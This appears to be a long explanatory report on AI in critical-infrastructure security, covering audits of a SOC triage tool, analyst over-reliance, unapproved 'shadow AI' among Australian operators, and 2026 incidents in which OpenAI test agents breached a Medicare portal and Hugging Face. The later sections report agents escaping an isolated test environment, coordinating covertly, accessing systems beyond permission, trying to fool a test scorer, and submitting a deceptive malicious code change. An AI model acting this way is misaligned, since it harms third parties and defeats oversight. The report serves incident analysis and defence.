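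When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without AI. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups had similar error rates, 54% and 48%. The paper's abstract mentions only that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. The order of the emails may explain part of the gap in missed attacks, since analysts with AI always saw the wrongly cleared email after the first five, while the unaided group saw the emails in random order.

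Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent clears, because they tend to agree with its decisions. Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they no longer had to read the harmless ones.

His figures also suggest that analysts who trust the agent too much still catch some of the attacks it misses. Suppose the agent recognises 80 of 100 malicious emails. Analysts who see its verdicts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If they also review the 20 that the agent cleared, they catch 54% of them, or about 11 more. Nobody would catch those 11 if the agent closed the emails without review. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how many harmless emails analysts must read to find them.

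In the university study, six experienced analysts used the agent in their everyday work on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Banstola and colleagues regard this as a sign that the analysts did not trust the agent blindly.

But in 34 of the 36 disagreements, the analyst considered the alert less serious than the agent did. The published figures imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. These may all have been correct, but the researchers had no independent check, so the study doesn't show whether analysts would have noticed a wrong one. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent.

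The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of invented answers and data leaks. They blamed inexperience, time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the AI is making decisions that nobody consciously handed over to it. These are opinions rather than measurements, though a few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check the AI's output.

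Most of them wanted AI to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. But if the electricity company's tool passed on just 5% of the alerts it now closes, analysts would receive 700 alerts a day instead of 200.

More human review can also cause a SOC to miss attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates a SOC whose analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When they reviewed all of the alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the detection rate also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismissed some attacks that the system had caught. The result depends on the assumed 90%, which may be too high, since Bono's unaided analysts recognised only about 80% of malicious emails.

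The auditor therefore recommends a review in which analysts decide before they see the tool's verdict. Each day, the SOC would add some closed alerts and a few staged attacks to their ordinary queue. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. The same research suggests that the AI's explanations can make over-reliance worse, but that they help when checking its answer is much easier than doing the whole task.

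The way a tool presents its evidence affects how easily people can check it. The university's agent at first described its search results in words, and analysts used it on only three alerts in about four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots captured directly from the sources, use grew, reaching 48% of alerts over the last four weeks. A screenshot shows that the source contained the information, but analysts still have to judge whether the agent drew the right conclusion from it.

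Fluent writing cannot replace such evidence. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* reports a small experiment in which analysts and graduate students sorted 65% of alerts correctly with confidence bars alone and 82% with bars plus written reasons. However, novices tended to trust the written reasons too much, and the experiment had no unaided comparison group.

### Changes and drift

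A tool may work differently after it has passed its tests, because the vendor can replace the model, as earlier cases showed, and the SOC's own staff can change the tool. At the university, analysts could write their own instructions for the agent, including when it should stop investigating, and they used these for 55 of the 108 alerts. The median similarity between the agent's drafts and the final reports was 98% with the analysts' instructions and 70% with the original ones.

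This suggests that analysts liked the agent's reports, but not necessarily that the agent became more accurate. An analyst who tells the agent to stop searching as soon as it finds an innocent explanation will get shorter reports and may also miss more attacks. The electricity company should therefore treat a change to the agent's instructions like a software update, by recording it, testing it and keeping the old version.

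An organisation's criteria for a suspicious event also change, and *REFINE* (2026) criticises triage systems whose rules don't change with them. The university's agent was uncertain about 15 alerts involving the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which analysts closed because students often set up such connections. The same tunnel from a substation would be alarming. Local knowledge can also expire. If the electricity company tells its tool to ignore tunnels while engineers test one, somebody has to remember to withdraw the instruction when the test ends.

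The auditor asks the SOC to repeat the staged attacks, with new variants, after every change, and to track the share of alerts the tool closes each week by alert type. If the tool closed 70% of remote-access alerts in April and 95% in June, there may have been less suspicious activity on the network, or the tool may be closing alerts it should have escalated. Staff need to find out which before they trust the new figure.

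### The failure drill

The Australian advice is for organisations to test how they would keep defending themselves if an AI tool failed, produced unreliable results or came under an attacker's control. The auditor starts by having the SOC switch the tool off for a shift. At ten minutes each, a day's 10,200 alerts would take 1,700 hours to review, a day's work for more than 200 people, and the company has eight analysts.

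Analysts can't review every alert by hand, so they need to know in advance which ones to handle first. The company decides to put alerts about substations and administrators' accounts first. During the drill, security staff stage an attack on a substation's remote access, and the auditor measures how long an analyst takes to notice it.

She then tells the SOC to assume that the tool has been wrongly closing one type of alert for a week. Staff can't review all 70,000 of the week's closures, but they can find the relevant ones if the audit trail records each alert's type and the tool's version. If they can't find them, they have practically no way to correct the tool's past decisions.

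The drill also gives analysts practice working without AI. Near the end of the university study, one analyst said of the AI agent, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". Analysts can lose the habit of manual triage fairly quickly, and new recruits may never develop it.

People may also be too slow to contain a failure. Participants in a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to update its incident-response guidance and examine how logging should change. Until then, the electricity company can at least give the night analyst the authority to switch the tool off.

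### Findings and sign-off

The auditor's report describes what she tested, what happened, what harm could follow and who must fix it. The SOC must remove the tool's ability to isolate computers before launch. The vendor must change the tool so that it passes on an alert whenever it can't read the relevant logs. People will continue to handle all alerts about remote access to substations, because the tool closed the alerts for four of the 25 staged attacks.

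The other results are encouraging but limited. For example, the tool escalated all 25 staged phishing attacks, but 25 successes rule out only a miss rate above about 11%. The company should stage more phishing attacks before it lets the tool close phishing alerts on its own.

The chief information security officer, not the auditor, decides whether to approve the tool and signs for the remaining risk, because whoever accepts the risk should also have the power to stop the project. The approval lasts six months and ends early if the vendor replaces the model. At first the tool only makes suggestions, in line with the July statement from the Australian Signals Directorate. It may later close alerts one type at a time, with new evidence for each type.

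### What certificates and standards cover

A vendor might offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 instead of this testing. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. An auditor working to the standard might check that the vendor has a procedure for testing its models and follows it, but not how many alerts about real attacks the electricity company's tool would close by mistake.

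*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) demonstrates the difference with a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles. The paper breaks the standard into 159 audit questions and adds its own scores for factors such as monitoring and whether a practice connects to the technical systems it governs. Of the items audited, 89.9% met the standard, but only 34.3% of those counted as high assurance under the paper's definition. Other definitions gave figures from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the company is fictional, a buyer can't use these percentages to judge real certificate holders, but they show how a practice can satisfy the standard while providing weak evidence about the system itself.

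OT security already separates the two kinds of assessment. Surve and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security management, while the IEC 62443 standards cover the technical design and security of industrial systems. A company wouldn't normally accept ISO/IEC 27001 certification as proof that a particular controller is secure.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It is guidance, not a certification. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It will review the comments before releasing an initial public draft, according to the law firm note *Cyber AI Profiles* (Farmer and Abutouq), and was still reviewing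 them in mid-November 2026, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). An operator can use the draft as a checklist, but should expect it to change.

ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems that apply more directly to a tool. They came out in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later became a European standard, EN 304 223. They cover an AI system from design to disposal, including its supply chain, documentation, testing, updates and logs. A vendor that meets them has probably made its tool harder to tamper with and easier to investigate. The requirements don't set a detection rate for a particular company's alerts, so a tool could meet them and still close the alerts for four of 25 attacks on substations.

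## Unapproved AI use in 27 Australian infrastructure operators

Researchers use the term "shadow AI" for the use of AI at work without the organisation's approval, security review or logging. An auditor can test a SOC's alert tool because the operator knows about it, but if an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot, the operator may not know there is anything to audit.

Most of the evidence on shadow AI comes from surveys of workers in general. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) asked infrastructure operators about it for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, which they believe is the first study of its kind. They work for CSIRO, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded their work.

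### The interviews

Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 people from 27 organisations. Ten of the organisations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. The researchers found participants through industry and professional networks and did not pay them. Each video interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

Three researchers first labelled the themes in six interviews together so that they would interpret the answers similarly. They then labelled the rest separately and met regularly to compare interpretations. They did not calculate how often two of them chose the same label or report how many participants raised each theme. Both choices are normal in this kind of research, but without the participant counts, readers can't convert the study's "several" or "many" into percentages.

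Eighteen of the 32 participants were executives or senior managers, and only one worked in security and risk. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose senior people because they can see how unapproved use interacts with the organisation's controls and legal duties. But managers mainly know about the use that their monitoring detects or that staff admit to. They may also have reasons to overstate how well their controls work.

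The interviewers also gave participants six risks to rank, including leaks of sensitive data and breaches of Australian infrastructure law. The answers therefore show what managers think of these risks, but not whether they would have raised them unprompted.

### Mostly chatbots, and no major incident

Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. Participants reported it among operational staff, developers, managers, and administrators with high-level access to systems. One participant admitted using it for a technical report.

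Staff mostly used public chatbots, especially ChatGPT, to draft and summarise documents or make sense of regulations. Some used Claude for code. Participants saw this as a way to get work done faster, and some blamed the organisation's own systems for it, with one mentioning databases from the 1980s. Another said that a company with five-year planning cycles can't move quickly enough to adopt a new technology.

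No participant reported unapproved AI agents or any unapproved use in safety-critical work. The researchers found no major incident, but they did find smaller ones. One organisation's logs showed a huge volume of documents going into ChatGPT. At another, someone breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Staff elsewhere had uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions.

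Many participants considered these incidents minor, sometimes because no customer data was involved. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think this is the wrong test for infrastructure. A drawing of a pumping station contains no customer data, but it could help someone plan an attack.

The lack of a major incident is only mildly reassuring. Even if the 27 organisations were a random sample and would all have noticed and reported one, the rule of thumb used earlier would rule out only rates above 3/27, or about one operator in nine. The finding about agents is also weaker than it looks. One participant said their organisation learned of AI systems built by staff only when the staff wanted to share them, so an agent that nobody wanted to share could have gone unnoticed. The interviews ended in April 2026, and by November *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) had presented a detector for unapproved agents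 on company computers.

### Three ways around the controls

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe three ways shadow AI weakens security. In the simplest, which they call "boundary bypass", an employee copies company data into an outside service, as happened with the drawings uploaded to ChatGPT. The company may see that somebody uploaded a file, but it often doesn't know why, and it can't control what happens to the copy.

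In "unassessed capability expansion", approved software gains AI features that nobody at the organisation has reviewed. Participants complained that vendors themselves switched on AI features, mentioned AI only in small print, or changed the model without saying so. Employees can also use an approved tool in ways nobody assessed. In one example, AI analysis revealed a colleague's pay without anyone breaking an access rule.

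The same thing could happen with more dangerous information. Suppose every engineer at a waterworks is allowed to open the staff roster, the site map and the list of broken alarms. An AI assistant that searches all three can tell any engineer which pumping stations will be unstaffed tonight and have no working alarm. Engineers could always have worked this out themselves, but they would have needed some effort and a reason to try. The access log would record only that someone with permission had read three files.

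Finally, technically skilled staff can install or build AI tools without approval, which leads to a "loss of observability". The systems that staff built and kept to themselves, for example, used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using a chosen set of documents. Such a system may hold copies of sensitive files and keep no record of who asked about them. Administrators are a particular problem. One participant said they could install anything, and they are often the people an operator would ask to find unapproved software.

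### Assurance erosion

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors. It requires operators to register important assets and report cyber incidents, and many must also maintain a risk management programme covering cyber security, suppliers, staff and physical hazards. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), part of the Department of Home Affairs, oversees these requirements. CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025) explains that operators must report cyber incidents with a relevant or significant impact even if AI caused them. It also advises operators to tell staff which data they may enter into AI systems, and to log the inputs and outputs of those systems, which operators can't do when an employee uses a chatbot on their own phone.

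Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues use the term "assurance erosion" for the growing gap between how an operator is supposed to control its work and how staff actually use AI. The operator can appear compliant but lack the records to prove that its controls work.

In a hypothetical case, a water company has an up-to-date risk programme and has trained all its staff. An engineer there asks a public chatbot to turn a 60-page pump manual into a short start-up procedure. The chatbot gets the maximum pressure wrong, a supervisor signs the procedure, and three months later a pipe bursts. The company's records list the engineer as the author and the supervisor as the approver, but they do not show that a chatbot supplied the figure, which model it was, or what material it was given.

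This example breaks each of the main assumptions that the researchers see behind the Act and similar laws.

| Assumption | What happened at the water company |
|---|---|
| The operator knows its systems and suppliers | The chatbot's maker was not on its list of suppliers |
| Monitoring covers activities that create risk | The engineer used a personal account |
| Investigators can reconstruct what happened | The company had neither the question nor the answer |
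| Someone is clearly responsible for each decision | Two people signed the procedure, but neither chose the figure |
| Compliance documents describe the real work | The risk programme said engineers wrote procedures from the manual |

The assumptions are the researchers' interpretation, and the study doesn't describe a real investigation that failed for these reasons. The researchers also inferred some of the risks from gaps in the operators' controls, because participants hadn't mentioned those risks. Still, it's hard to see how the water company could trace the wrong figure unless the engineer admitted using AI and had kept the conversation.

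Even before chatbots, operators could look compliant without being secure. Slay's (2026) *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* found that company boards commonly vouch for their own risk programmes. iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"* reports her finding that the Act had produced "documents" and not demonstrations of effective risk management. Shadow AI makes this weakness worse, because a board that relies on documents is even less likely to notice when they no longer describe the work.

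Slay suggests considering assurance from a qualified expert outside the company. People she consulted also wanted reviews of whether controls work instead of audits of procedure. At the water company, such a reviewer might pick ten operating procedures and ask where each safety limit came from. That could expose the chatbot's figure before anyone started the pump, even if the reviewer didn't know AI had been used.

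The government accepted all six of her recommendations, according to *Review of the SOCI Act*, a note by the law firm White & Case. Tougher rules for risk programmes took effect on 10 June 2026. CISC's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program* lists risks that operators must address by 10 June 2027, including offshore remote access to business-critical data and the use of "advanced, novel and emerging technology". techpartner.news' *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules* confirms that this technology includes AI. An operator that considers only the AI it has bought could still miss a chatbot that an engineer uses without approval.

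Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure* shows that the tougher rules apply to electricity, gas and water but not to telecommunications. Some communications companies in the study may therefore face weaker requirements than the water companies, although their staff reported much the same behaviour. Another proposal, described in HWL Ebsworth's *Under lock and SOCI*, would expand the definition of a cyber security incident to expressly include those involving AI and software agents.

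### What operators have tried

A few of the organisations blocked public AI tools outright. One did so early in ChatGPT's rise and was the only organisation to report no shadow AI, which its participant attributed to the block. It also had databases from the 1980s, so its staff had at least one of the usual reasons to look for outside help. The block may well have worked, but the participant could report only that nobody had observed any use. Participants from other organisations pointed out that people have their own devices and can photograph a screen.

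Every organisation blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, following government advice. This was probably easier to enforce than a general ban because staff who wanted a chatbot could use another one.

Many organisations provided an approved alternative to public AI tools, usually Microsoft Copilot, and some waited until it was available before restricting the public ones. Participants expected an approved tool to reduce shadow AI, and it also lets the operator keep records. But staff kept using public tools when they found the approved one inadequate.

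If an approved assistant can search the company's files, staff no longer need to upload them to ChatGPT, but it may also reveal salaries or which pumping stations are unguarded to employees who shouldn't have that information. Operators should therefore check who can read which files before they switch it on, and test it by asking for sensitive information from an ordinary employee's account.

Monitoring was more common than outright blocking. Organisations used security software to see which AI services staff visited and to detect uploads of sensitive data. Some preferred this to a ban because they could talk to the employees concerned and find out which tools people wanted. At one organisation, the software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, or about 60 each working day for someone to review. Another participant said that monitoring worked only "to some extent". It can detect an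 engineer uploading a pump manual to an AI service, but it can't detect when a wrong figure from the AI's answer is copied into a procedure.

The December 2025 guidance recommends inventories, but they did not feature prominently in participants' accounts. In a submission to the Internet Security Alliance, Lovejoy (2026) proposes requiring operators to keep a registry of the AI systems and agents in critical environments. The submission presents the view of Kyndryl, a technology services company that offers such a registry. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues note that many proposals like this assume the organisation already knows about the AI or can easily find it. An inventory won't include a chatbot that an employee has just started using. It is more useful for approved software, where the operator can ask each vendor which AI features exist and record when they change.

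Nearly all the organisations relied heavily on training and awareness. The training covered how to handle sensitive data but rarely mentioned shadow AI. This seems easy to fix, since participants thought most incidents came from ignorance rather than malice.

The water company could easily add a line to its approval form asking whether the author used AI, which tool, and who checked the result against the source. This would catch some use on personal phones, which monitoring misses. It would work only if engineers could answer honestly without getting into trouble, and the supervisor would still have to check the pressure in the manual.

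### Does strict approval drive use out of sight?

Several participants warned that bans push staff to use AI on personal devices. One said that once that happens, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". If they are right, an operator that tightens its rules could know less about its staff's AI use than one that tolerates unapproved tools.

*Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. These figures don't show that strict rules cause people to hide their AI use, since some may not want their manager to know that a machine wrote their report, whatever the policy is.

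The Australian interviews also give some reason to doubt that strict approval requirements cause most shadow AI. Participants said staff used chatbots before there were policies on them and kept using them after approved tools arrived. Many of the organisations allowed access to public tools. Strict requirements can hardly explain use in organisations without them, though they may affect which tools staff turn to after a ban.

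A ban can reduce AI use and hide what remains. Suppose that 800 of a company's 1,000 employees use public chatbots, 700 on company computers and 100 only on their phones. When the company blocks the chatbots, 400 of the 700 stop using them and 300 switch to their phones. That leaves 400 users, but none of them appear in the company's logs, so it could wrongly conclude that everyone had stopped.

The company will probably leak less data this way, because photographing a 60-page manual is tedious. But it will find it harder to trace a wrong figure, since all the remaining conversations are on personal phones. This is a good reason to block chatbots on computers that hold network diagrams or engineering drawings, and to offer a logged alternative to people who write procedures.

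An operator could test the objection by asking staff anonymously about their AI use before and after a block, and comparing the answers with its logs. The CSIRO study has no such comparison. Its interviews can't show whether the objection is right, because they include just one organisation that reported no shadow AI, and there was no independent check on what its staff did.

Participants complained that approval was slow as well as strict. Some organisations had long budget cycles, and others had put off paying for an approved tool. An operator could remove one reason for bypassing the process by promising an answer within two weeks, while keeping its security checks.

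### Attempts to measure dependence on AI

Interviews can't establish how much an electricity or water supply would suffer if its AI failed. The RAND Europe and AISI project aims to give British regulators and operators a way to monitor this. It studies energy and water in detail, and food and telecommunications more briefly. The researchers are using interviews, surveys and existing documents, and testing their ideas in workshops with operators, regulators and other specialists. They also work through scenarios of how the risks might develop.

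The project assesses exposure and fragility separately, and operators with similar exposure can differ in fragility. For example, two water companies might both use AI to forecast demand. If only one has kept staff who can forecast by hand, the other is much more fragile. The project also looks at dependence on a few vendors and at failures that spread between connected systems. These problems can grow for years without causing an incident, so counting incidents would miss them.

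RAND Europe has not announced any results from the project. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a separate report by RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila, covers simulated crises with officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. It does not measure how much British infrastructure depends on AI.

CSIRO is also running a larger survey with AISI funding. *Have your say* (2026) invites senior leaders in water, health, energy, communications, transport and banking to report which AI systems they use and how common shadow AI is. No results have appeared yet. The survey could provide the percentages that the interviews lack, but it also relies on senior people to report behaviour that their staff may be hiding from them. Both projects would get a better picture of shadow AI by also asking engineers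 and control-room staff to report anonymously which AI tools they used in the last week.

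## Reconstructing what AI agents did: the 2026 incidents

In 2026, during OpenAI's own tests, its AI agents got into an Australian government website and the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents left enormous numbers of records, but OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the government website intrusion in them. It learned of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion about a week after it happened.

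The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a utility's own agent would misbehave. They are more useful for learning what an investigator needs after an incident.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine reached non-public files on a web portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The portal let researchers look up aggregate statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the incident to 18 June. The same magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, puts it at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. Both dates can be right, because it was still 18 June in California. Investigators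 comparing logs from two countries have to resolve such differences first, which is easier if everyone records times in one standard, such as UTC.

According to the email OpenAI later sent, the agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

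| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
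| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI held the records of its agent's run, which is presumably how it knew about something as small as a test file. Services Australia held the portal's logs, the only records that could show whether anyone else had used the same weakness.

OpenAI found the Services Australia incident through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face breach in July. The records gave Services Australia no protection until someone searched them. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

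ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks validating the facts. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information. Services Australia's response supports his view. Because its staff had the server and could test it, they confirmed the vulnerability four days after first seeing the email, with a weekend in between.

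Nobody on the Australian side had noticed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had rejected some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way through. But public websites routinely reject requests, often because someone has mistyped an address, so a few more may not stand out. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed the breach.

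The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to the agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, although the agency's security operations centre works around the clock.

On 18 September, the agency was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. A briefing for the minister that afternoon said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data", but this meant little while the check was unfinished. The statement closely resembled OpenAI's email, except that OpenAI had described files its agent did read and one it created.

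The 83 days also matter for deciding how long to keep logs. An agency that deleted detailed server logs after 60 days would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account. The EU's AI Act sets minimum log retention periods for some systems, but an operator should also consider how late it might hear about an intrusion.

The number of affected websites changed as people read more records. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared entirely normal. The later timeline describes the agent trying and failing to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

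On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says these include mandatory reporting by AI companies, and that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements but sets no rule or start date. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Until a law takes effect, an Australian operator whose systems an outside agent enters depends on the AI company choosing to tell it.

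### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Instead, agents left each other messages on an internal server meant for software packages, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They downloaded four private code repositories.

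OpenAI's August technical report shows that the company had several chances to act earlier. An internal team saw agents using such a message board in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and preserved its storage, but the incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July.

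Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In June and early July, at least, OpenAI had the logs and alerts, and people investigated them, but it had no rule that would have stopped the tests until somebody understood what the agents were doing. A waterworks could have the same problem if its night shift can see that an agent is acting oddly but has no instructions on when to shut it down.

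Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

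Hugging Face's investigators had found two other matching details, the name of an OpenAI server and the account at the third company. Operators should therefore keep account names, server names and similar identifiers quickly searchable, since another organisation may need to compare them with its own.

### How investigators followed 1,200 agents

OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days on OpenAI's premises.

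| Investigator | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own servers and alerts, the agents' messages and transcripts, and details from Hugging Face | It was investigating itself |
| METR and Redwood | A copy of the main message board, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and answers from OpenAI staff | Mostly 7 to 13 July, seven agreed questions, and no access to the main model involved |
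| Hugging Face | Its own servers and accounts | It could see what the agents did there, but not their instructions |

The investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from the roughly 1.2 million entries in the copy of the message board. They estimated when the agents sent each one and used AI models to sort the messages by topic and search the transcripts. This let them count about 1,200 agents that used the board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

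They also tried to establish who had directed whom. One agent had handed out hundreds of tasks, and other agents had passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to this coordinator. With a sample that small, the true share of agents could plausibly be between 15% and 49%.

The agents had chosen their own names, which caused confusion. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents were also hard to tell apart because many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server until early July.

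METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits on the analysis, or about $300 per transcript. They still had to rely on AI analysts that they describe as often unreliable. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change with a misleading description to a private Hugging Face repository, and the AI analyst did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst did this on purpose.

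They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the model's share of the activity at roughly 5%. An operator that has a model check that model's own logs runs a similar risk, so it should at least have people read a sample of the logs.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agree that two models were involved, that an internal research model carried out most of the activity, and that the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported early on that they were also looking for answers to the test.

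Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The explanations overlap, since Greenblatt lists finding solutions among the agents' other reasons, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer, but removing the impossible tasks might do more.

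The two investigations were not fully independent of each other. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. It also drew on their work for its own. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They took no payment beyond the computing credits, and say that, except where they note it, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

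One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argues that the report cannot count as independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. The objection is reasonable, but the investigators did contradict the simpler story about stolen answers, and OpenAI let them come back twice when they said their data was incomplete. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants AI companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and, ideally, having independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

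A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Some activity is missing from the transcripts. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards work, so the outside investigators had no mandate to check OpenAI's claim that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

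### What six agencies advise about agents

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, eleven days before the first agent left a message for other agents on OpenAI's server. The directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

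They warn that it can be hard to hold anyone accountable for what a group of agents does. In their invented example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records. One plans, another looks up information and a third acts. Each agent's log covers only part of the work, so if the result is wrong, the organisation may be unable to tell which agent caused the error. Agents may also start further agents that staff don't know about. Rerunning the task may not reproduce the error. Full logs are long and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

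The agencies advise giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a register of approved agents. Operators should log privilege changes, the tools agents use and what those tools return, and keep unified logs of exchanges between agents. People, not agents, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should have no write access to logs. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

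Separate identities would have made the Hugging Face investigation easier, because investigators would not have had to tell the agents apart by names the agents had invented. Logging exchanges between agents is harder when the operator doesn't know they are communicating. OpenAI's agents used a server that was never meant for messaging, so a log of approved channels would have missed their messages. Operators also need to watch for unusual activity on any system that several agents can reach.

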